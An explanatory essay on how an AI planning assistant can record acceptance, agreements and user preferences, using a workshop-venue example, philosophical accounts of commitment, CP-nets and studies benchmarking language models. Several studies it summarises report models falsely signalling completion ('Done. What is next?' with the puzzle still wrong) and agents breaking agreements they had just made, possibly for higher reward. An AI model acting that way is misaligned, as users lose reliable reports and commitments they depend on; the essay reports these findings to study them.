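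Saget and Guyomard take their notion of acceptance from the philosopher L. J. Cohen, for whom accepting a claim means adopting it as a premise for any relevant decision or argument. Acceptance is all or nothing, unlike confidence, which comes in degrees. People can choose what to accept, though they usually can't choose what to believe. Someone can accept a claim because it is useful, even with no evidence that it is true. Conceding or admitting a point in discussion can therefore express acceptance without belief.

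The philosopher Michael Bratman also separates acceptance from belief, but he treats acceptance as relative to a context. People may take something for granted in one decision and leave it open in another without changing what they believe. The assistant can accept 60 participants when it chooses a room and 50 when it orders lunch, without changing its estimate. If an entry contains only "accepted: 50", someone may use the lunch figure for the fire-safety plan, so the record should include the purpose.

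### Cautious and optimistic records

A record-keeper also needs a rule for replies that fall short of explicit agreement. Lascarides and Asher compare two such rules. The computer scientist David Traum's cautious model of grounding counts a claim as agreed only after an act of acceptance. An earlier, more optimistic version of their own theory treated every claim as agreed unless somebody denied it.

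Traum's rules and the optimistic rule both give the wrong result when two people tell a short story together. Suppose the first speaker says that the room went dark and that Max turned out the light, and the second adds, "And John drew the blinds." Traum's rules, as they stand, treat the addition only as a new assertion, although the second speaker has accepted the start of the story by continuing it. The optimistic rule treats it as agreed that John drew the blinds, although the first speaker hasn't yet responded.

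Lascarides and Asher count as agreed only what follows from both speakers' contributions. That includes what was said about the dark room and about Max and the light, and the claim that the light was at least part of the cause of the darkness. The first speaker also suggested that the light was the whole cause. This isn't agreed, because the second speaker's mention of the blinds rules it out, even though nobody said "no".

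Mistakes in an optimistic record also take longer to notice and can do more harm than mistakes in a cautious one. When a cautious record leaves a settled matter open, the assistant might ask again about a budget that the user thought they had dealt with. This is irritating, but the user notices at once and can correct it. If an optimistic record lists an unexamined claim as a fact, nobody notices until someone relies on it, perhaps by paying a deposit for 60 people.

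The cautious rule therefore makes sense for contracts and payments, and the optimistic one for a draft agenda that anyone can change. People seem to adjust their standards similarly. Poelitz and colleagues describe a study by Monk in which groups discussed the layout of a bank. A shared space for writing up the discussion improved people's memory of the arguments but not of the solutions. The suggested explanation is that the groups already insisted on mutual acceptance for solutions, which mattered most to them, but let arguments stand unless somebody clearly objected.

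Walker's grades suggest a compromise in which the evidence is stored along with the claim. An entry such as "8,000 euros, stated by the user; the assistant moved on without objecting" lets people use the figure for now and lets a later reader see that nobody confirmed it.

### How language models behave in conversation

These rules assume that a reply helps predict what the other party will do later. Experiments with language models give reasons to doubt this.

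Early studies found that models mostly skipped the steps that establish understanding. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 300 human conversations about emotional support, English lessons and charity donations. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, GPT-3.5 wrote the message instead. Its messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a simple acknowledgement.

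Training on preferences, in which a model learns to produce the kinds of answers that raters favor, seemed to be part of the cause. The longer the researchers trained a small open model this way, the less its use of these acts matched that of the human supporters. In the training data, 13.8% of preferred answers contained questions, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask more questions didn't solve the problem. In the emotional-support conversations, its follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, far above the human rate of 28%, and they still often came in different places from the human ones.

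*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed real conversations with OpenAI models in WildChat, a public collection, and in Bing Chat. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the assistants in 2% of theirs. In a third dataset, people who played the assistant also asked for clarification only 2% of the time, so the gap between users and assistants is weaker evidence about the models than it seems.

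The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model and 3% with a person, although the tasks also differed. Yet the models acknowledged what users said more often than the human assistants did, so an "I understand" from these models was poor evidence that they had understood. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In WildChat, 12% of conversations began with a user turn that addressed a misunderstanding, and after such a turn, the next user turn had a 30% chance of addressing one too.

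Shaikh and colleagues also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests. Depending on the request, a model should ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or just answer. Seven models averaged 23%, below the 33% that random choice would give. They did almost perfectly when they only had to answer, but asked the right kind of question in about 2% of the other cases. A small Llama model reached 54% when a separate predictor chose which kind of question it should ask. But predictors of the same kind had selected the test requests, which probably favored this method. Some labels are also debatable. For example, a model fails on "What causes tailbone pain?" if it answers without asking for more detail. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

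In Poelitz and colleagues' benchmark, wrongly accepting a statement has visible results. Forty people each solved puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text chat. One partner saw a target pattern of four pieces and described it, and the other had to find those pieces among 24 similar ones and arrange them. The model was the describer for half the participants and the builder for the rest. In half the pairs, the describer could also see the builder's work.

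Pairs solved more puzzles with the shared view. In earlier studies of human pairs, people who lost the shared view checked and clarified more to compensate. The pairs with GPT-4.1 made fewer clarifications and repairs when they lost it, and most of their messages were acceptances such as "Done. What is next?", sometimes while the puzzle was still wrong. When one participant asked "is that right?", the model answered that it couldn't see the person's progress and gave the next instruction. Another participant had the model rotate a piece by 90 degrees, and in the next puzzle it placed the same piece unrotated again. The study tested only one model, with ten people in each combination of role and view, so its results don't establish how common such failures are elsewhere.

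In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested whether models act on what they have agreed. Two agents shared a limited supply of resources, such as wood and stone, which each needed for its own private projects. They could exchange up to five messages each and then placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, neither earned points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds, in scenarios that each model could solve alone when it had all the information.

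When the agents' interests conflicted most, they earned 63% of the best possible joint score when they could exchange messages and 18% when they couldn't. They still ordered too much in 15.7% of all rounds. A language model that labelled the transcripts found that agents had broken an agreed division in 41.7% of those rounds.

In one game, an agent proposed to take two stone and eight wood and leave its partner eight stone and two wood. The partner accepted. When ordering, the first agent worked out its best purchase from scratch and asked for all ten wood, so both got nothing. In its private reasoning, it roughly recalled how much stone the partner would take but not the wood split it had proposed, though the exchange was only a few messages old. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) treats whether agreements survive compression into long-term memory as a separate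 question.

Agents sometimes told their partner what to take, usually in their first message, and some partners agreed too easily. In the first round of games with fixed projects, partners followed 20% of these proposals exactly, and about two in five of those cases led to a worse result than the pair could have reached. Overall, Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of such proposals and GPT-5 mini accepted 21%.

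Yao and colleagues also ran 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen in which both agents could see each other's projects from the start. Rounds in which the agents misunderstood each other's situation fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but broken agreements hardly changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%. The labels are approximate because the labelling model agreed only moderately with human raters. The researchers suspect that the agents fail to retrieve the agreement when they decide, though they haven't fully distinguished this from deliberately breaking it for a higher reward. If they are right, an assistant that has agreed to order 50 lunches should look up that agreement just before it places the order.

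## How to record one party's preferences

Once the assistant has acknowledged that the user prefers the old library, they share a fact about the user, but the preference is still the user's. If the treasurer prefers the college, that can also be common ground, because both facts can be true. But if the notes leave out who prefers what and record both the library and the college as "the best venue", they contradict each other and wrongly suggest a dispute.

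### What an entry should contain

| Field | Entry for the library | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | the user | A colleague takes it for the group's choice |
| Options compared | the library over the college; no view on the town hall | Someone assumes that the user has rejected the town hall |
| Conditions | if no more than 50 people come | The assistant keeps the library for 70 people |
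| Strength | would give up the hot lunch for it | Nobody knows what to cut when money is short |
| Scope | this workshop only | The assistant books the library for every later event |
| Stated or inferred | stated in the chat | A guess carries as much weight as a statement |
| Date | stated on 3 March, confirmed on 20 April | The entry outlives the reasons for it |

The entry has to name the options because a planner can't tell from "the user likes the library" which venue the user would choose if the town hall became available.

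Conditions and scope are easy to confuse. A condition changes the user's ranking when it is met, as in "I'd rather have the college if more than 50 people come." Scope limits where the ranking applies. If the user says "This is only for the spring workshop," the entry gives no ranking for any other event.

An agent should record a stated preference in the user's own words. If it infers a preference, it should record the evidence, such as "chose the library for the last two workshops", so that a later reader can check whether the user chose the library only because the college was closed on those dates.

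### Preferences that depend on other choices

Most of these fields need only a few words, but conditions multiply quickly. A plan with six decisions and three options for each has 729 possible outcomes, too many for a user to rank. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman et al., 2011) describes a compact way to record such preferences, called a conditional preference network or CP-net. The user only makes simple comparisons and doesn't have to give numerical scores.

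If the user and the assistant set attendance aside and still have to choose a venue and a day, they can build a CP-net in three steps.

1. They list the variables and the values each can take. Here the venue can be the library or the college, and the day can be Friday or Saturday.
2. For each variable, the user names the other variables that affect the preference. These are its parents. The user prefers the library whatever the day, so the venue has no parents. The preferred day depends on the venue, because students fill the library on Fridays and the college canteen closes on Saturdays. The venue is therefore the parent of the day, and an arrow runs from venue to day.
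3. For each variable, the user ranks its values under every combination of its parents' values. These rankings make up the variable's preference table.

| Variable | Value of the parent | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | none needed | library ≻ college |
| Day | library | Saturday ≻ Friday |
| Day | college | Friday ≻ Saturday |

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to, other things being equal". Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this reading with a remark by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He was only comparing tables of roughly the same height, wood and price.

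Let x and x′ be values of a variable X, u a combination of values for X's parents, and y a combination of values for the remaining variables. A row that ranks x above x′ given u means that, for every y, the party prefers the outcome (x, u, y) to (x′, u, y). The first row of the table thus compares the library and the college on the same day.

In this example the three rows are enough to rank all four outcomes:

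- The library on Saturday beats the library on Friday, by the second row.
- The library on Friday beats the college on Friday, by the first row.
- The college on Friday beats the college on Saturday, by the third row.

Larger networks often leave some outcomes unranked, but finding the best one is still easy. The planner starts with the variables that have no parents and gives each its preferred value. It then follows the arrows, giving each variable the value that ranks highest given its parents' values. Here the planner chooses the library and then Saturday. Boutilier and colleagues call this procedure a forward sweep and prove that it finds the single best outcome as long as the arrows don't form a loop and no ranking contains a tie.

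The sweep also works when some values are already fixed. If the library has no free dates, the planner sets the venue to the college, and the third row then gives Friday. An assistant whose notes contain only "library, Saturday" might well change the venue and keep the day, which would give the user the worst of the four outcomes, the college on a Saturday.

A CP-net can also imply comparisons that the user never thought about. In this one, the library on its worse day still ranks above the college on its better day, because a preference about a parent variable outranks a preference about the variable that depends on it. The user may not have meant this, so the assistant can ask whether the library would still be the better choice if only Fridays were free. If the user would then prefer the college, the preferred venue depends on the day as well, and the arrows form a loop. Whether a network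 with a loop is consistent depends on its tables. One remedy that Boutilier and colleagues mention is to merge the variables, so that the user ranks the four combinations of venue and day directly.

CP-nets don't record how strong a preference is. Suppose the user also prefers a hot lunch to sandwiches, whatever the venue, but the budget won't cover a hot lunch at the library. The user must then choose between the library with sandwiches and the college with a hot lunch, and the separate rankings of venues and lunches don't show which they would prefer. Some other models give each variable a numerical weight and add up the weights, but this works only under stricter assumptions about how the preferences combine. For a workshop, it is enough to note that the user would give up the hot lunch to keep the library.

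### Extracting preferences from conversation

Few users will fill in preference tables, so an assistant has to work out most entries from what they say. *Commitments to Preferences in Dialogue* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2011) gives rules for turning a conversation into a partial description of each speaker's CP-net. The descriptions are partial because people reveal their preferences a little at a time, and sometimes discover them as they talk.

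Cadilhac and colleagues give the example "I want to go to the mall to eat something." Under their rules, the preference for the mall depends on the preference for eating. If the speaker doesn't want to eat, the record contains no preference for or against going to the mall. A simple dialogue system would store going to the mall and eating as two separate wishes, so it would still try to get the speaker to the mall after a friend had brought them lunch.

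The same applies if the user says "I want the library so that we can use the archive" and the archive turns out to be closed that week. The assistant can't assume that the user still wants the library or that they now want the college.

The rules treat "and", "or" and "if" differently:

| What someone says | What the rules record | When only part of it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| "I want fish and wine" | The speaker wants both | Either one is better than neither |
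| "Let's meet Thursday or Friday" | The speaker wants at least one of the two | One day is enough, and the second adds nothing |
| "What about Monday, in the afternoon?" | The speaker wants Monday and, if it is Monday, the afternoon | If it isn't Monday, the time of day stays open |

Taking a speaker's words literally can misrepresent their preferences. Someone who says "I have got afternoons on Tuesday and Thursday" is offering a choice of days, so the rules treat this "and" as an "or". People also reveal preferences without stating them. Asking "Shall we meet sometime in the next week?" commits the speaker to a preference for meeting in the next week.

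To handle such cases, the rules take into account how each remark relates to earlier ones. In more than 30% of the segments in the conversations that Cadilhac and colleagues used, speakers helped work out a plan for satisfying a preference that someone had already revealed. In another 10%, they revised or corrected an earlier preference.

The rules distinguish several kinds of correction. A speaker who offers the 27th and then remembers a seminar has withdrawn the offer, so a preference against the 27th replaces the preference for it. If two people agree on a week, find that their calendars clash, and one says "okay, that week is not going to work," the rules drop that week as a condition for the rest of the plan. They don't record a preference against it, because neither person has started to dislike it. Likewise, if the library has no free dates, the assistant should write "library unavailable"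 and leave the user's preference unchanged, because it may need that entry again if another group cancels.

Sometimes nobody can tell what a correction applies to. If one person asks "Could we meet the 25 in the morning?" and the other answers "No, I can't", the problem may be the date or only the morning. Under the rules, nothing changes until the conversation makes clear which one it is.

The resulting record contains what speakers have committed to, which may differ from what they would like best. A person who suggests Monday may have hoped for Friday, and the suggestion shows only that Monday is acceptable. The rules are less reliable when one speaker goes along with the other. In one dialogue, a speaker calls a two-hour meeting "deadly" and adds "but, let us do it anyways". The rules then list two hours among that speaker's own preferences, although the reply probably commits the speaker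 only to attending.

Cadilhac and colleagues developed the rules on 20 dialogues from Verbmobil, a collection of conversations in which people arrange meetings. They tested the rules on three other dialogues with 75 segments in total. Three annotators who knew nothing about formal models of preference marked the preferences in each segment and how these changed.

| Judgment | Rules and annotators agreed | Annotators agreed with each other |
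|---|---|---|
| Which preferences a segment expresses | 75.6% | 77.9% |
| Whether it adds or updates a preference | 91% | 92.7% |
| Whether it corrects one | 85.7% | 81% |

The rules agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But the test covered only three dialogues, all about scheduling. The rules also need an analysis of how the remarks fit together, which Cadilhac and colleagues had not yet automated. Some of the disagreements probably have no right answer. When a speaker proposed lunch together and then a meeting from one to three, some annotators thought the meeting preference depended on the lunch preference, and others thought the two were separate.

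In *Preference Extraction and Reasoning in Negotiation Dialogues*, Cadilhac (2013) extended the method to other conversations and extracted the preferences automatically. One set of conversations came from games of The Settlers of Catan, in which players barter for resources. Using the extracted preferences, Cadilhac predicted the players' trades better than simpler methods that didn't track preferences properly.

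### How well language models follow preferences

Assistants built on language models usually don't apply explicit rules like these. The model reads the conversation, or part of it, and has to identify the user's preferences and act on them. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test how well models do this.

The simplest case is a preference the user has stated outright. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow such preferences later in a conversation. For example, a user might say "I don't like jazz" and later ask what to do in New Orleans, where an ordinary answer would include jazz clubs. When ten turns of unrelated conversation separated the two messages, most models followed the preference in fewer than 10% of their answers.

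The models had often failed simply because they didn't check the user's preferences. On questions about restaurants for travellers, OpenAI's o1-preview followed the preference in 50% of cases after ten turns. Adding one sentence that reminded it to consider the user's preferences raised this to 98%. After 300 turns, the reminder raised its score from 14% to 98%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2% with or without it. Much stronger models have replaced these ones from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants. However, a reminder is easy to add, and an assistant can give itself one by reading the user's entries before it recommends anything.

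Preferences that change are harder to handle. In *Know Me, Respond to Me*, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025) simulated users whose tastes shifted over as many as 60 sessions, for example after discovering a gluten allergy. Models then chose among four replies, only one of which fitted the user's current situation. The best of 15 models, including GPT-4.5, got 52% right, compared with 25% for guessing. An assistant may remember a user's allergy and still suggest the wrong restaurant. On average, the models scored 72% at recalling why a preference had changed, but 43% at recommending something that suited the new preference and 36% at applying what they knew about the user to a new kind of task.

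In that benchmark, the users mostly say that their preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests the case in which they don't. Its simulated users talk with an assistant for six months and mention events in their lives, some of which change what they want. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but doesn't say so in the conversation about the new job. Later the model has to choose among five replies, and one of the wrong ones suits the old preference.

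Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models that answered all 4,245 questions, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. This is possible because Li and colleagues removed questions with an obvious answer, keeping only those that five models, four of them among the 25, had answered wrongly without seeing the history.

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Outdated preferences are therefore a real but fairly small source of error in this test. The models also did badly when preferences had not changed.

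Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences. The models scored 28.5% and 63.5% with the full history. They did no better with only the relevant conversations (27.0% and 58.0%), so the length of the history wasn't the main obstacle. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference, the scores rose to 49% and 69%, but GPT-6 Astra still chose the wrong reply about half the time.

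One date in an entry may not be enough, because the reason for a preference can change after the user states it. Suppose that on 3 March the user asked for the library as the venue, then mentioned in April that the colleague who had founded the group there was retiring and wouldn't come. The March message is still the latest statement about the venue, but the reason for it may no longer apply. A search of the conversation for "venue" would miss the April message. In HorizonBench, Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when it saw only the ten messages that best matched the question by keyword. An assistant could instead add a line to the entry when it reads the April message, such as "founder not coming; check whether the user still wants the library".

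Other preferences stay the same but hold only in some situations. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants to stress classical methods in papers with Dr. Chen, who has objected to newer ones, and computational methods in papers with Dr. Park, who favors them. In each of the paper's 756 test cases, a model read eight earlier sessions and had to work out which preference applied to a new request. The paper breaks each preference into requirements and measures precision, the share of the requirements a model listed that belonged to the user's preference, and recall, the share of the user's requirements that the model found. None of the ten models, the newest from early 2025, exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. Much of what the models listed was therefore wrong or belonged to another situation, which is the mistake that a scope field should prevent.

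Models also confuse one person's preferences with another's. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) hid preferences in everyday tasks, such as polishing an email that mentions what the user eats. Some of the texts came from other people. OpenAI models up to GPT-5 got 42.1% of questions right when the preference was the user's own, but only 17.5% when they had to tell someone else's preference from the user's. The second figure varied widely between models and settings. If the user pastes in the treasurer's email praising the college, an assistant that makes this mistake may conclude that the user has changed their mind.

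### Conflicting and mistaken preferences

These benchmarks need a correct answer for every question, which limits how they can handle conflicting preferences. Zhao and colleagues put contradictory preferences into some conversations and counted the later one as correct. The models followed the later preference more often than when it was the only one in the conversation, perhaps because the additional mention drew attention to the subject. In CUPID, a user can have opposite preferences about the same thing, but the situation determines which one applies.

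Neither design covers a user who wants the library, also wants a building without steps, and then learns that the library has steps at the door. Both wishes still apply to this workshop, so the assistant needs to know which matters more to the user. These tests don't measure whether it has found out. They also don't cover a plan that has to suit both the user and the treasurer.

The tests catch some wrongly inferred preferences and miss others. PrefEval counts an invented preference as an error only if the answer also goes against the user's real one, so a model that invents a harmless preference can still pass. The reminders that improved the scores also led models to invent more preferences. CUPID is stricter because every unsupported requirement lowers a model's precision. *PersonaMem-v2* suggests that stereotypes are one source of wrong guesses. Models scored 48.9% when the user's preference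 fitted a stereotype about people like them, and 33.0% when it went against one.

Even the correct answers in HorizonBench rest on an inference about how an event would change someone's preference. For 60 of the questions, Li and colleagues showed three annotators the old preference and the conversation about the event. In 86.7% of cases, at least two of the three picked the new preference that was the benchmark's correct answer. In the rest, a sensible reader might have updated the entry differently.

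Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. The participants rated six preferences related to an event they were planning, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by three points or more on a seven-point scale. The share rises to 45.7% if the threshold is two points, though some of those shifts may be ordinary fluctuation. So when the user mentions the founder's retirement, the assistant has good reason to check the entry about the library, but not to overwrite it. It could ask, "Do you still want the library now that the founder isn't coming?" HorizonBench gives no credit for asking, because the model has to pick one of five ready-made replies.

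## Whether accepting a preference commits the assistant to it

Suppose the user, asked about the founder's retirement, says they still want the old library, and the assistant answers, "All right, the library." Both now know what the user wants, but it isn't clear what the assistant has committed to. Like "Fine, the library then", the reply could acknowledge the wish, promise to book the library or endorse it as the best venue. It could also mean that the assistant adopts the preference and also ranks the library above the college.

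The assistant may pay the deposit without asking again only if the user, or whoever controls the money, has given permission. Its own reply can't give that permission.

In most planning conversations, such a reply is best understood as the assistant's commitment to act as though it wanted the library. The assistant doesn't have to think the library is the better building. Some theories of conversation seem to imply a stronger commitment, however, and in some circumstances the user would be right to infer one.

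### What the reply responds to

"All right" gets much of its meaning from the message before it.

| The user's message | What "All right, the library" most naturally does |
|---|---|
| "I'd love to hold it in the library" | Acknowledges the wish and probably undertakes to plan around it |
| "Please book the library" | Undertakes to book it |
| "The library is the better venue" | Accepts the claim, at least for planning |
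| "Which is better, the library or the college?" | Endorses the library |
| "You can book the library if it costs under 2,000 euros" | Acknowledges the permission and perhaps undertakes to use it |

Condoravdi and Lauer, in *Imperatives*, give a reason not to treat every acceptance as a commitment. They criticize the linguist Paul Portner's theory that an imperative adds an item to the other person's to-do list. If this happened automatically, anyone who heard "Have a drink!" would be committed to drinking. Adding the item only when the other person accepts would not solve the problem, because people can accept advice without committing themselves to follow it.

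Suppose the assistant says "Try the college" and the user says "All right." The user can choose the town hall the next day without breaking a commitment. But if the user says "Book the library" and the assistant says "All right" and then books nothing, the assistant has broken a commitment. This is probably because the user is relying on the assistant to make the booking, whereas nobody was relying on the user to take the advice.

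### How one party's goal becomes another's

Several formal theories have a rule by which one party takes on another's goals, but they disagree about what exactly it takes on.

In one of the scheduling conversations that Cadilhac and colleagues analysed, one speaker asks whether the two should meet in the next week, and then asks, "What days are good for you?" The other replies that they have some free time almost every day except Fridays. Under the rules, this reply commits the second speaker to a preference for meeting in the next week, because the reply helps work out that plan. By the same reasoning, if the user proposes the library and asks which of its rooms to take, an assistant that answers "the reading room" is committed to preferring the library.

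This is adoption only in a weak sense, because these rules use "preference" for any outcome that the speaker is ready to help bring about. The rules also leave open whether a bare acknowledgement adds the preference to the speaker's own or changes nothing. "All right, the library" could therefore mean that the assistant accepts the plan or only that it heard.

Asher and Lascarides propose a more general default, which they call Cooperativity. If a party has publicly committed itself to intending something, the other party normally intends it too. In their notation, where I stands for "intends" and > for "normally implies", the rule is P(a,D) Iₐφ > I_b φ. They derive it in three steps, which for the library would be as follows:

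1. The user has publicly committed to intending that the workshop be in the library, so the user normally prefers that outcome.
2. In a cooperative game, if one party prefers an outcome, the other normally does too. The assistant therefore prefers the library.
3. A party that prefers an outcome and believes that there is a way to achieve it normally intends it. The assistant therefore intends the workshop to be in the library.

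The second step is the weak one because it is only a default. The planners are cooperating, but they both know they favor different buildings, and this knowledge blocks the step. The assistant can still intend to book the library, so its intention must be based on something other than a shared preference.

Schlöder, Venant and Asher, in *Aligning intentions*, reach a similar rule without assuming shared preferences. They treat a public intention as a commitment to the claim that something will eventually happen, unless circumstances unexpectedly prevent it. They prove that once B has shown that it understands A's intention, B normally comes to share it. Formally, C_B C_A ◇φ normally leads to C_B ◇φ, where C means "is publicly committed" and ◇ means "eventually".

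The proof assumes that each party aims to reach agreement with the other on the issues they raise, and that neither misreports its own commitments, for example by denying a claim it has made. If the planners have agreed to disagree about which venue is better, the first assumption fails for that issue, but it can still hold for what to book.

In this theory, B takes on an intention, which fits an undertaking better than an endorsement. But Schlöder and colleagues derive a parallel result for assertions. If the user says "The library is the better venue" and the assistant shows that it has understood, the default prediction is that the assistant will come to share the claim. The assistant's evidence about the college's larger rooms is a reason to depart from that default, but the user can't take it into account unless the assistant mentions it.

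Condoravdi and Lauer's "cooperation by default" is much weaker. An agent that has no view about another person's goal adds the goal to its own preferences, but at the bottom. In their example, a stranger in Palo Alto asks how to get to San Francisco and is told to take the train. The person giving directions now slightly prefers that the stranger get there, but not enough to accompany them. Any conflicting preference overrides a goal at the bottom of the ranking. This rule could explain why an assistant with no opinion about venues would help to book the library, but not why one that leans towards the college would.

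In *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, Roberts (2023) makes the other party's acceptance an explicit step. In this theory, "Book the library" is a proposal that the assistant adopt a goal. If the assistant accepts, the goal joins a public list of goals it is committed to pursuing. Roberts keeps these lists separate from the common ground and from the open questions, so accepting the instruction adds no claim about which building is better.

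In Roberts's theory, the common ground reflects everyone's goals. Once a son has accepted his father's instruction to finish his homework before surfing the web, it is common ground that he must finish it first. Similarly, once the assistant has accepted the instruction to book the library, it is common ground that it should do so. But a colleague who reads "The assistant should book the library" in the workshop notes could easily take it as advice about venues rather than a goal the assistant has taken on. Writing "The assistant has agreed to book the library" avoids the problem.

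### Wanting something all things considered

Adopting a preference can mean two different things, and Condoravdi and Lauer's account of how people act on conflicting wishes helps to separate them. People have desires, moral principles and obligations that conflict. To act, they have to combine these into one ranking. The items at the top of that ranking are their effective preferences, the ones that guide what they do.

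Ordinary desires can conflict, but an effective ranking has to be consistent, meaning that if some of its outcomes can't all come about together, at least one of them must rank below another. Someone can sensibly say that they want rain tomorrow so that a picnic is cancelled, and also that they want it to stay dry so that they can go hiking. But "Please, rain tomorrow!" followed by "Please, don't rain!" sounds like a change of mind. According to Condoravdi and Lauer, this is because an imperative publicly commits the speaker to an effective preference, and therefore to acting as though they had it.

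Condoravdi and Lauer's most useful examples for the library are concessions. In one, the speaker says, "OK, go to Paris then since you want it so much!" The speaker can't naturally add "I don't want you to", but can add "I didn't want you to." In another, the speaker tells someone to go through a door but adds that, because it is officially prohibited, "I wish you would not." Condoravdi and Lauer explain that the speaker's effective preference has changed, while the earlier wish remains but is subordinate to it. The speaker can say "wish" because the verb can express a desire they no longer expect to be fulfilled.

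"The library it is, though I would choose the college" works in a similar way to an imperative. "Would choose" describes a choice the assistant isn't going to make. "The library it is, but I don't want to book it" is much odder, because the assistant seems to be reopening the decision.

An assistant can therefore let the user's preference guide its actions without coming to like the library more. An undertaking requires only that the assistant act on the preference. That is also all the user can check, by seeing whether the assistant sends the booking request.

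### Conceding a claim without having to defend it

An assistant can also go along with the user's claim that the library is better while stopping short of endorsing it. Walton and Krabbe describe this possibility in their book *Commitment in Dialogue*, and Yamada (2012), in *Dynamic Logic of Propositional Commitments*, turns their distinction into a formal logic. People who assert a claim have to defend it if the other party asks for a justification. People who concede a claim only have to let the other party use it in arguments. An assertion includes a concession, since nobody can assert something and then forbid others to argue from it, but a concession doesn't include an assertion:

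[a-cmt]ᵢ φ → [c-cmt]ᵢ φ

The first expression means that party i has the commitment that comes with asserting φ, and the second means that it has the commitment that comes with conceding φ.

Yamada calculates these commitments by giving each party two sets of possible situations. One contains the situations that fit everything the party has asserted, and the other contains those that fit everything it has asserted or conceded. Asserting φ removes the situations in which φ is false from both sets, while conceding φ removes them only from the second.

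Suppose the user says the library is the better venue because the group first met there, and the assistant answers, "All right, let's take that as given." The user then argues that the library, as the better venue, deserves a paragraph in the invitation. The assistant has to let the user argue from that premise or withdraw its concession. But if the treasurer asks why the library is better, the assistant can say that this is the user's view and that it granted the point for the sake of planning. If it had asserted the claim, it would have to give the treasurer a reason.

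Agreeing that the library is better is also separate from committing to book it. The assistant could agree and still decline to book the library because it costs too much. It could also book the library without agreeing to any claim about its quality.

An endorsement can also be hard to take back in this logic. Yamada handles a withdrawal by deleting the original act from the record and recalculating what follows from everything else the party has said. Suppose the assistant has asserted that the library has the archive, that whichever building has the archive is the better venue, and that the library is the better venue. If it withdraws only the last assertion, the first two still commit it to the same conclusion, so it has to withdraw one of them as well.

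Yamada leaves open whether a party who said something only because of the other's claim may take it back without penalty once the other withdraws that claim. In the workshop, the user might have given up the hot lunch because the assistant called the library the best venue. If the assistant later withdraws that endorsement, it should tell the user that the lunch decision depended on it.

### Testing the readings on the workshop

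Four situations help distinguish the possible meanings of "All right, the library". The table separates adopting a preference as a guide to action from adopting it as the assistant's own wish.

| What the reply did | Can it add "though I would choose the college"? | What must it say if asked which venue is better? | What if the user switches to the college? | May it say "we prefer the library"? |
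|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the preference | Yes | Its own judgment | It updates the entry | No, only the user does |
| Undertook to act on it | Yes | Its own judgment | The user has released it | No, but it may say "we're using the library" |
| Adopted it as a guide to action | Yes | Its own judgment | Its reason for acting is gone | Only in the sense that both are acting on it |
| Adopted it as its own wish | No | Its own judgment, which may differ from its wish | It still wants the library | Yes |
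| Endorsed the library as best | Not without explanation | The library, with reasons | It still has to defend or withdraw the claim | Yes, if the user also prefers it |

The first test rules out the two strongest readings of "The library it is, though I would choose the college." The assistant can endorse the library and still say it would choose the college only if it uses a different standard for each claim. For example, it might mean that the library is best for people who care about the group's history, but that it would choose by room size. It should then say so, because the word "best" alone doesn't show that the standards differ.

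When the user asks which venue is better, the assistant's earlier acceptance is irrelevant to the answer. The assistant based its judgment on the size of the rooms, which hasn't changed. It can say, "The college is better because its rooms are larger, but I'm booking the library because you chose it." It should now say that the library is better only if it has learned something about the buildings or is using the user's criteria.

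The idea that the assistant makes the user's preference its own is hardest to defend when the user changes their mind. An assistant that had done so would still want the library after the user lost interest, and might even argue for it. An endorsement also lasts, but for a better reason, because it is an assertion about two buildings and the user's new preference doesn't make it false. A task is different, since the user can release the assistant from it.

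According to Roberts, an accepted goal lapses once the party has achieved it, once it turns out to be impracticable, or once the larger plan it served has been abandoned or achieved in another way. In Roberts's example, a mother tells someone to visit Aunt Agatha in Nebraska to keep her company. While waiting for the flight, the traveller decides to bring the aunt to Chicago instead and buys her a plane ticket. The aunt will still have company, so the traveller can drop the goal of going to Nebraska.

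An assistant should be careful with that last kind of release. Even if the college would make the workshop more successful, the user may want the library for its own sake. The assistant would have to ask before treating the venue as merely a means to a successful workshop and booking the college. If the user does switch to the college, the assistant is no longer committed to using the library, though it still has to cancel any reservation it made there.

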